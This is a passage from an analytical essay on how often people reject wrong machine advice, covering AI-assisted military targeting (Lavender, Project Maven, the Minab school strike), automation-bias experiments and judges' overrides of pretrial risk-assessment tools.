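No rejection rate has been published, but officers could not have removed more errors than the number of names they rejected. If 10% of the 37,000 entries were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 errors. Officers who rejected 1% of the names could have removed at most 370 errors, leaving at least 3,330.

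The 1% is made up, and the 10% may be off, so the table shows how much depends on the error rate:

| Share of the list that was wrong | Wrong entries | Most that a 1% rejection rate could remove | Fewest left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,850 | 370 (20%) | 1,480 |
| 10% | 3,700 | 370 (10%) | 3,330 |
| 20% | 7,400 | 370 (5%) | 7,030 |

The calculation assumes that the result from the sample held for the whole list, which chance alone makes uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate at the time could plausibly have been from about 7% to 14%. At 7%, a 1% rejection rate could have removed at most a seventh of the errors. The lower thresholds that B. described probably raised the error rate later, but nobody has reported by how much.

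The 10% error rate also depends on whether the intelligence staff used the right standard. They checked whether each person in the sample belonged to Hamas, but Abraham's sources disagreed about what that meant. One wondered whether it included someone who helped Hamas without being on its payroll, or someone who had left. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the training data included civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. Under a stricter definition, more than 10% of the sample would have been misidentified.

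The 3,330 figure is a number of names on a list, not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake. Officers didn't attack everyone on the list, and bombs sometimes hit a house after the target had left.

The check for male targets shows how a reviewer might reach the limit. If a tenth of the wrong entries had been women, and officers had rejected every woman and no men, they would have rejected 370 names, or 1% of the list. Every rejection would have been correct, giving perfect override precision, but the officers would have missed nine in ten errors.

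A real log would also contain refusals unrelated to whether the target was a militant. An officer whom Abraham calls "C." said that the army would not attack a junior target in a tall building because it did not want to use an expensive precision bomb on him. Officers could also call off a strike if they expected it to kill more civilians than the limit, which the sources put at 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war. Such a refusal may save many lives, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked who the target was. C. said that it made little difference to the officers when a strike fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting.

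### Where people approve targets in Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and many other feeds on one map.

CSIS describes how a detection can turn into a strike. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around an object they detect in imagery, and analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the label. A user selects the object as a target. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking into account distance, fuel and the time needed. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface.

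People can therefore disagree with the machine about what an object is, whether to attack it, or what to attack it with. An analyst who corrects "tank" to "tractor" might prevent a farmer's death, which matters far more than a commander's choice to replace a drone with a jet because the jet is closer. An override rate for Maven would combine these two kinds of change unless the Pentagon reported them separately.

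CSIS argues that the platform can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, for example, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, a smaller team might study each target for longer, which could improve judgment.

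But that depends on how many targets the commanders ask for. CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Vision of Humanity cites a US Central Command count of more than 13,000 by 9 April, so the average after the first day was about 300 a day.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is an average for a whole military, in which many teams can work at once, so it isn't comparable to the 20 seconds B. said he personally spent looking at a name. If ten teams shared the work equally, each had more than 14 minutes per target, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. To estimate how much attention each target received, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets and when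 they started.

The most often quoted accuracy figures for Maven, about 60% for the system and about 84% for human analysts, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. They measure object identification, such as whether something in an image is a tank, so they do not show that 40% of Maven's strike recommendations were bad. A system that misses a tank has made an identification error but has not recommended anything a person could reject. Correctly identifying a truck also does not establish that destroying it would be lawful.

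The figures give some support to having analysts check the labels, since the people were more accurate than the software. They don't measure how many of the software's errors an analyst would catch, which depends on whether people and software fail on the same images. An analyst who sees a yellow box may also judge an image differently from one who sees no box. Experiments with simulated drone strikes can test this directly.

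### Civilian harm before and after Maven

Researchers without a log of approvals can still examine whether strikes harmed fewer civilians after AI was introduced. Shabibi (2026) tried this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, using data from Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, reports that the software reached US special forces at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017.

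Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports Airwars figures on alleged US strikes. Airwars documented 64 strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes that killed at least 79 in the two years after. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

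Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, while the minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Even the rise in deaths per strike may have little to do with AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule that had required near certainty for strikes there. A looser rule could raise civilian deaths per strike regardless of the software used. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and his narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair. Readers could take the headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, to mean that AI caused the rise, which the numbers can't support.

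The US military keeps secret which strikes Maven aided, and may not always know itself. In February 2024, US strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), a senior US official said weeks later that AI had helped to identify the targets, but Central Command afterwards said it did not know whether this was true. A spokesperson for the US-led operation told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The military can't calculate an override rate without knowing which strikes began with a machine's recommendation.

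People also disagree about which strikes were mistakes. Shabibi describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results.

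The commander was right to approve this strike, according to the military's own finding. If Barakat's account is true, the commander accepted a terrible error, yet Maven might still pass a test of object identification, because there was a vehicle on the road. Somebody had to decide that the people in it were a threat. An accuracy figure for vehicle detection doesn't cover that decision, and neither would an error rate based only on the harm claims the military accepts.

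### The Minab school

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, killed at least 168 people. More than 100 of them were under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation. It had been open for several years and had its own website.

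In March, the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises these as finding that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also cites media reports that a US database still listed the building as a military object.

The role of AI remains disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error. heise reported growing indications that target acquisition relied on Maven, though apparently not on a chatbot. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

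Whether a person or a program proposed the target matters less for human approval than it may seem, because an officer who relied on the old entry would have found nothing wrong in either case. Additional officers using the same database would also have agreed, so requiring more signatures would not have helped. Officers needed to check the target against a source that did not depend on the old entry, such as recent imagery or the school's website.

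A later article, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. They said that senior officials bypassed the warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the military as an institution could have discovered the error, even if the file itself gave no sign of it.

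Whether the approving officer judged badly depends on whether the warnings reached him. If he knew that such entries were years old, he had reason to ask for a new check, and approving without one was a failure of judgment. If nobody told him, he may have reviewed the file as well as anyone could, and the responsibility lies with those who knew. Human Rights Watch blames the military for failing to take all feasible precautions, a criticism that applies in either case.

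With more than 1,000 targets on the first day, rejecting the school would have raised the override rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a count of overrides, this rejection has the same weight as the rejection of an empty warehouse. An error rate also weights all errors equally, so a low rate would be little reassurance if the few errors included schools.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

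During the same war, US officials did catch a serious error, but very late. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays a September 2026 CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

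Officials treated the report like any other. Sources told CNN that military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. These accounts do not link the error to Maven.

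This is good evidence that people can still reject a machine's conclusion after others have accepted it and begun to act. The stakes may have helped, since boarding the ship by mistake could have led to a conflict with China, while another look caused only a short delay. However, the accounts don't include the reason for the closer look, and the officials may just have been lucky.

Any override log would probably have missed the episode, because the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer outside any formal process for approving targets. By the time commanders saw the claim, it looked like a colleague's work, and they had no reason to think a machine had produced it. Commanders are less likely to ask for the ship's manifest if they believe an analyst has already read it than if they know the claim came from a chatbot.

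One success is also little evidence of how often officials catch AI mistakes. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, and the armed services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. To estimate the catch rate, investigators would also have to check how many of the AI-assisted reports that nobody questioned were false.

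## Experiments that measure how often people reject wrong machine advice

Experimenters decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they don't have to search for errors that nobody noticed, as investigators measuring a catch rate in the field must. They can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, which gives c and f directly. They also control what participants see, so they know whether an attentive person could have found the error. But the participants are usually students or online volunteers, nobody's life depends on the answer, and the advice is wrong far more often than a usable system's would be.

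### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right. It told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random, and they never learned whether their answers were correct.

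When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 American adults in the second, online experiment did so 67.3% of the time. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% and the online group's from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

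These figures don't show how often people followed wrong advice, because a robot that disagrees at random is sometimes right. For the students, the published numbers allow an estimate. If their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall, they gave way about 53% of the time when the robot was wrong and 72% when it was right. (The same calculation for the online group gives 70% and 62%. That conflicts with the paper's finding that people in both experiments gave way less often when they had been right, so the assumption probably fails there.)

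The robot was also wrong whenever it agreed with a mistaken student, and students almost never changed an answer that the robot had agreed with. With those rounds included, half the advice was wrong, and students overrode about 21% of it. They caught about 34% of the errors and rejected about 9% of the correct advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. The error rate and override rate alone would have been enough to calculate that students caught at most 43% of the errors.

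Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The students would have done better by ignoring the robot, but they had no good way of knowing that. They could no longer see the marked picture, and their average confidence in the answers they gave up was only 49 out of 100. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if that had been true, deferring to it would often have been sensible. The frequent disagreements were only weak evidence that the robot was unreliable, because even a perfect robot would have disagreed with a typical student in three or four of the 12 rounds, and in six or more about 9% of the time.

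When the robot disagreed with them, participants were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This suggests that the imagined consequences of killing affected how much evidence they required. According to the paper, the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats.

### Aircraft that people could check

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of it was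 wrong.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with some background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, this switching rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it combines responses to good and bad advice. The people who switched least may have been better at rejecting errors, or they may have ignored useful corrections. The paper reports that among participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy after the AI's advice rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. That supports the paper's interpretation for this group, but the paper does not report separately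 how often people followed wrong advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated an earlier survey experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, it used only the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a civilian.

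These rates are low partly because of which rounds the paper counted. The paper describes its analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets who received AI advice in 44% of their five easy rounds would produce about 519 rounds with advice in total, and the paper counts 516. So it seems to have included rounds in which the AI only repeated the cadet's first answer. If that answer was wrong, the cadet had no reason to switch and would not count as having followed bad advice.

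A rough correction assumes that first answers were as accurate as practice answers, which were 77% correct for cadets and 52% for civilians. On that assumption, about 11% of cadets and 35% of civilians gave up a correct answer when wrong advice contradicted it. The apparent counting problem also undermines the paper's claim that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, because many of those people had probably just kept an answer that was already right.

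Even 35% is well below the 53% estimated for the students in the drone experiment, most likely because people could check the aircraft, while the students had only a fading memory of a picture. An officer with recent imagery in the file is in a position more like the cadets', while one with only a name and a score is closer to the students.

The gap between cadets and civilians remained after controlling for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. This is some evidence that military education reduces deference, though according to the paper it isn't proof. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians and earned a small course bonus for completing it. The paper recommends similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers, who may behave differently from these future officers.

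The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description hardly affected how often the young civilians switched. The paper interprets this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it did not help the cadets. Outside the laboratory, relying on such a description would usually be reasonable, provided the testing was honest.

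*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in a military moral dilemma, also found participants wary. Several questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser said they had followed it blindly. But people rarely describe their own decisions as blind, so these statements are weaker evidence than what the cadets did.

### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

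In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles that people can solve for themselves with some effort, but that have an obvious wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

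Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it on each question, and did so a little more than half the time. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, they followed 73.2% of the wrong answers.

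That figure of about three quarters overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have reached the same wrong answer alone. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.5% when a faulty chatbot was available, a drop of about 14 points. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where people did. So in roughly a quarter of those consultations, the chatbot probably led someone to miss a question they would otherwise have got right, though people adopted its answer in four fifths of them.

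An override log would record an acceptance whether a person already believed the wrong answer or gave up a correct one to follow the machine. The first person would need to become better at the task, while the second might only need to trust their own reasoning more. One way to separate the two cases is to ask people for an answer before showing them the machine's, as in the drone and aircraft experiments.

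Asking people how sure they are would not reveal that they are following wrong advice. Participants with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

The third experiment tested whether people would do better with payment and feedback. Some of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of the correct advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

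Participants became better at telling wrong advice from correct advice, and their d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more correct advice as well. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. But it does show that people who work with machines can get better at catching errors. An army that stops checking whom its strikes killed, as Abraham's sources said Israel's did for junior targets, gives up feedback that may help reviewers improve.

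### What a time limit changes

In the second Pennsylvania experiment, a time limit made almost no difference to how often people followed the wrong answers they consulted. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no limit. People with the limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% for people without it. The limit was longer than the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. said he spent on each target, though the tasks are very different.

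It did reduce how often people found the right answer instead. An analysis of all three experiments sorted each consultation of a wrong answer into three outcomes. Without the limit, people adopted the wrong answer about 76% of the time, replaced it with the right one 18% of the time, and replaced it with a different wrong one 6% of the time. With the limit, the shares were about 80%, 6% and 14%. (The 80% doesn't quite match the 72.3% from the experiment itself, but neither figure suggests a large rise in acceptance.)

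In a Stanford Daily opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) wrote that the limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The paper does report an odds ratio of 3.19, with a wide confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88. But these odds compare the wrong answers people adopted with those they successfully corrected. The odds tripled mainly because successful corrections became rare, not because people gave in three times as often.

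In these figures, the limit lowered the share of wrong answers that people overrode only from about 24% to 20%, while successful corrections fell by two thirds. An override log would show little change. The lost corrections matter most when a reviewer has to supply an alternative, such as a different weapon or a corrected location. They matter less when refusing is enough, as when a commander refuses to strike a school.

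Time pressure also reduced people's unaided accuracy on the puzzles from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same time limit, frequent users of the chatbot answered 71.3% of questions correctly when its answer was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A commander who must decide quickly therefore has a stronger reason to use an accurate aid but is less able to notice or correct its mistakes. Whether the aid is worth using under time pressure depends on how often it is wrong.

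Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds. Those rounds had both a tighter time limit and aircraft that were harder to see, so the result does not isolate the effect of the time limit.

### When errors become rare

In all of these experiments, about half of the advice was wrong or random. A system that performed this badly would probably not stay in use for long, so reviewers in the field usually look for much rarer errors. Psychologists who study visual search, such as screening luggage for weapons, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Reviewers looking for wrong recommendations may show the same effect.

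Some of this effect would occur even if reviewers never got bored. In the signal detection model, the best threshold for rejecting a recommendation rises as errors become rarer, because a suspicious-looking file is then more likely to be a false alarm. The table shows the result for an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, when a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection:

| Aid error rate | Override rate | Catch rate | Errors accepted per 10,000 |
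|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 85% | 146 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 44% | 56 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 10% | 9 |

Her skill is the same in every row, but her catch rate falls from 85% to 10%. A better aid therefore needs fewer overrides, but she also stops a smaller share of its remaining errors. Fewer errors get through in total, though the improvement is smaller than the aid's accuracy suggests. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% reduces accepted errors only from 146 to 56.

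An organisation may measure the catch rate on a poor aid and wrongly assume that it still applies to a good one. If planners expected this reviewer to catch 85% of errors at an error rate of 0.1%, they would predict one or two accepted errors in 10,000 recommendations, but the reviewer would accept nine.

Real reviewers may do worse than the ideal one because a reliable machine gives them little reason to stay alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This fits the prevalence effect, but steady performance might also make people complacent regardless of how rare errors are. Trust is a simpler explanation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes earlier studies in which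 people were more willing to trust a more accurate machine, which is reasonable except when the machine is wrong.

The laboratory experiments could therefore overstate how often people catch errors in the field, where errors are rarer. They could also understate it, because trained officers who know that people may die might check more carefully than students earning course credit. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

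The high error rate may also explain part of the benefit of feedback in the Pennsylvania study, where the catch rate of participants who learned their results after every question rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. These participants could discover that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Reviewers given the same feedback about an aid that was right 99 times in 100 would mostly learn to trust it.

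## Judges who depart from risk-assessment recommendations

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk assessment, which uses the defendant's record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or face a new arrest. Judges' override rates for these tools are far higher than the near-zero rates that worry critics of military targeting. Researchers can therefore use court data to study whether people who often reject a machine's recommendations make better decisions than they would by always following them.

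### From a record to a recommendation

Many pretrial tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The tool's designers derived the weights from a dataset of 750,000 observations.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool gives points for factors such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges, and being on probation or parole. One total, from 0 to 73, predicts missed court dates, and another, from 0 to 30, predicts new arrests. Each total falls into one of six bands, and the pair of bands determines the recommendation. The tool recommends release without conditions in about 25% of cases and release with check-ins by phone or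 in person in about 59%. It recommends detaining the remaining 16%, the defendants in the top band for new arrests.

The score is a prediction, but the cut-off for detention is a policy choice about how much risk to accept. If the city had recommended detention for the top two bands, the same decisions by judges would probably have produced a different override rate.

The judge's report also contains information that the tool does not use, such as the details of the charge and the defendant's address. In one example, the tool recommended release with in-person check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering children. A pretrial services officer recommended a harsher decision, citing evidence of mental illness and the defendant's existing release on similar charges. Judges in this city therefore have a chance to improve on the tool. But they usually decide from the report before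 the hearing, which is held by video and generally lasts less than five minutes.

### Harsher and more lenient overrides

A judge can override the tool by detaining someone it recommended releasing (a harsher override) or by releasing someone it recommended detaining (a lenient one). Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Harsher overrides were slightly more common than lenient ones, at about 3,800 compared with 3,300, because the tool recommended release much more often.

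These figures depend on how the researchers treated money bail, which a defendant must pay, or pay a deposit on, to leave jail. They counted defendants who paid as released and those who didn't as detained. If a judge set the same bail for two people whom the tool recommended releasing, and only one could afford it, the researchers would count the judge as following one recommendation and overriding the other.

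The tool never recommends money bail, so one could also count every use of money bail as an override. About 31% of all defendants had to pay bail and paid it. Judges released at most 9% of all defendants against a detention recommendation, so at least 22% paid for a release that the tool had recommended without payment. Adding them would raise the override rate from 18% to at least 40%.

### Kentucky's return to old habits

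In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges already had access to the scores, so Albright could study what the recommendation added. She compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group.

Some of that rise might have come from the scores, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and some judges had been ignoring them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases in which they had not, she finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors, even though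 judges learned nothing new from their low scores.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lowers the judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. If so, some judges agreed with the tool because agreeing had become safer, without changing their view of the defendant. Her results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because judges may also have seen the recommendation as state policy that they ought to respect.

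Judges may follow a recommendation even when it is a mistake. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence recommended by guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. The study resembles the laboratory experiments with wrong advice, except that the judges were sentencing real people.

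The effect of Kentucky's 2011 policy faded. A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without payment rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released 37% of these defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation in nearly two thirds of cases. Since about two thirds of these defendants were eventually released, many of those with money bail must have paid it. If only the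 defendants who stayed in jail counted as overrides, the rate would be about one third.

On either count, Kentucky's judges were not automatically following the recommendations. The rates don't show whether the defendants the judges singled out were more dangerous than their scores indicated, or whether the judges treated similar people alike. Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A single override rate for the state would not reveal this racial difference. The judges may have been responding to details of the case that the score left out, or they may have been discriminating.

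### Outcomes that nobody observes

To tell whether an override improved a decision, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Court records show whether someone a judge released against the tool's advice missed a hearing or was arrested again, but nobody can observe whether someone jailed against its advice would have fled. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way.

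Researchers can therefore measure override precision directly only for lenient overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, the averages that Angelova and colleagues report imply that about 29% of defendants released against a detention recommendation later missed court or were rearrested. The figure was about 14% for defendants released in line with a recommendation.

The other 71% of lenient overrides do not show that the judges chose well. Most defendants at every level of risk stay out of trouble, so a judge who released high-risk defendants at random would also have been right most of the time. A better test is whether the judge could have released the same number of people with less misconduct by choosing different ones.

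To compare the judges with the tool, the researchers needed to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They couldn't assume that these defendants resembled released defendants with the same score, because judges may have detained the ones who looked more dangerous. Considering the extremes didn't help much either, because the share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

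### Comparing strict and lenient judges

The researchers avoided this problem because chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so within a given shift and period, each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Yet some judges released just over 70% of their defendants and others more than 95%.

The researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would have been a good estimate of this rate, because no outcomes would have been missing and her defendants would have been typical of the city's. No judge released everybody, but several came close. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points,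 and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

They then made the same estimate for defendants below each of a series of risk scores. The estimate was 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing, who were just over 80% of the total. This is how the tool would have performed at that release rate if it had made the decisions itself.

Each judge was compared with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, the tool was assumed to release the 90% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who followed the tool's ranking but thought the city jailed too many people would override the tool often, yet have exactly the same misconduct rate as the tool at that release rate. The comparison therefore doesn't penalise judges for being stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers.

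Misconduct averaged 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool, 10% did better, and 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. They kept the 90% and 10% figures in the version the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025.

The gaps in outcomes are smaller than those shares might suggest. Of every 800 people the judges released, about 127 missed court or were arrested again. That number would have been about 118 if people had been released by lottery and 110 if the judges had followed the tool's recommendations. The comparison with the lottery is also much less certain than the comparison with the tool. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the lottery has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true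 share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The plausible range for the share who did worse than the tool starts at about 78%.

### What the comparison assumes

The method works only if judges receive similar defendants, and the researchers checked that the defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges within shifts. The line must also hold beyond the judges it was fitted to. When the researchers allowed it to curve, the estimate for all defendants fell from 14.7% to 13.5%. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the worst or the best about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

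Many studies that compare strict and lenient judges assume that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a strict judge would release. This assumption is false if some judges are better than others at recognising risk. The researchers avoided it by estimating only the average misconduct rate of each group of defendants.

One weakness in this evidence is that judges influence what happens after release. Judges who performed well were 9 percentage points more likely than the others to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision reduced misconduct, these judges may have done better partly by helping defendants, not only by predicting their behaviour more accurately. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail doesn't change misconduct, but that doesn't show whether treatment does.

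In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues varied whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendations. In a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai and other colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that the tool alone did worse than the judge.

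The two studies used different tools and measured performance differently. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the tool's recommendations as issued, so a cut-off that was too strict would worsen the tool's results. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by matching release rates. A tool can therefore rank defendants better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its designers chose the wrong cut-off.

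### Why frequent overrides need not help

In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge's override rate was no guide to the quality of the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the two. The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. (The division is rough. The stronger group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%.)

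The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool didn't have. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the tool's data, and the two models performed almost equally well. The stronger judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so they were probably learning something useful from the rest of the report. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the extra information made their decisions worse.

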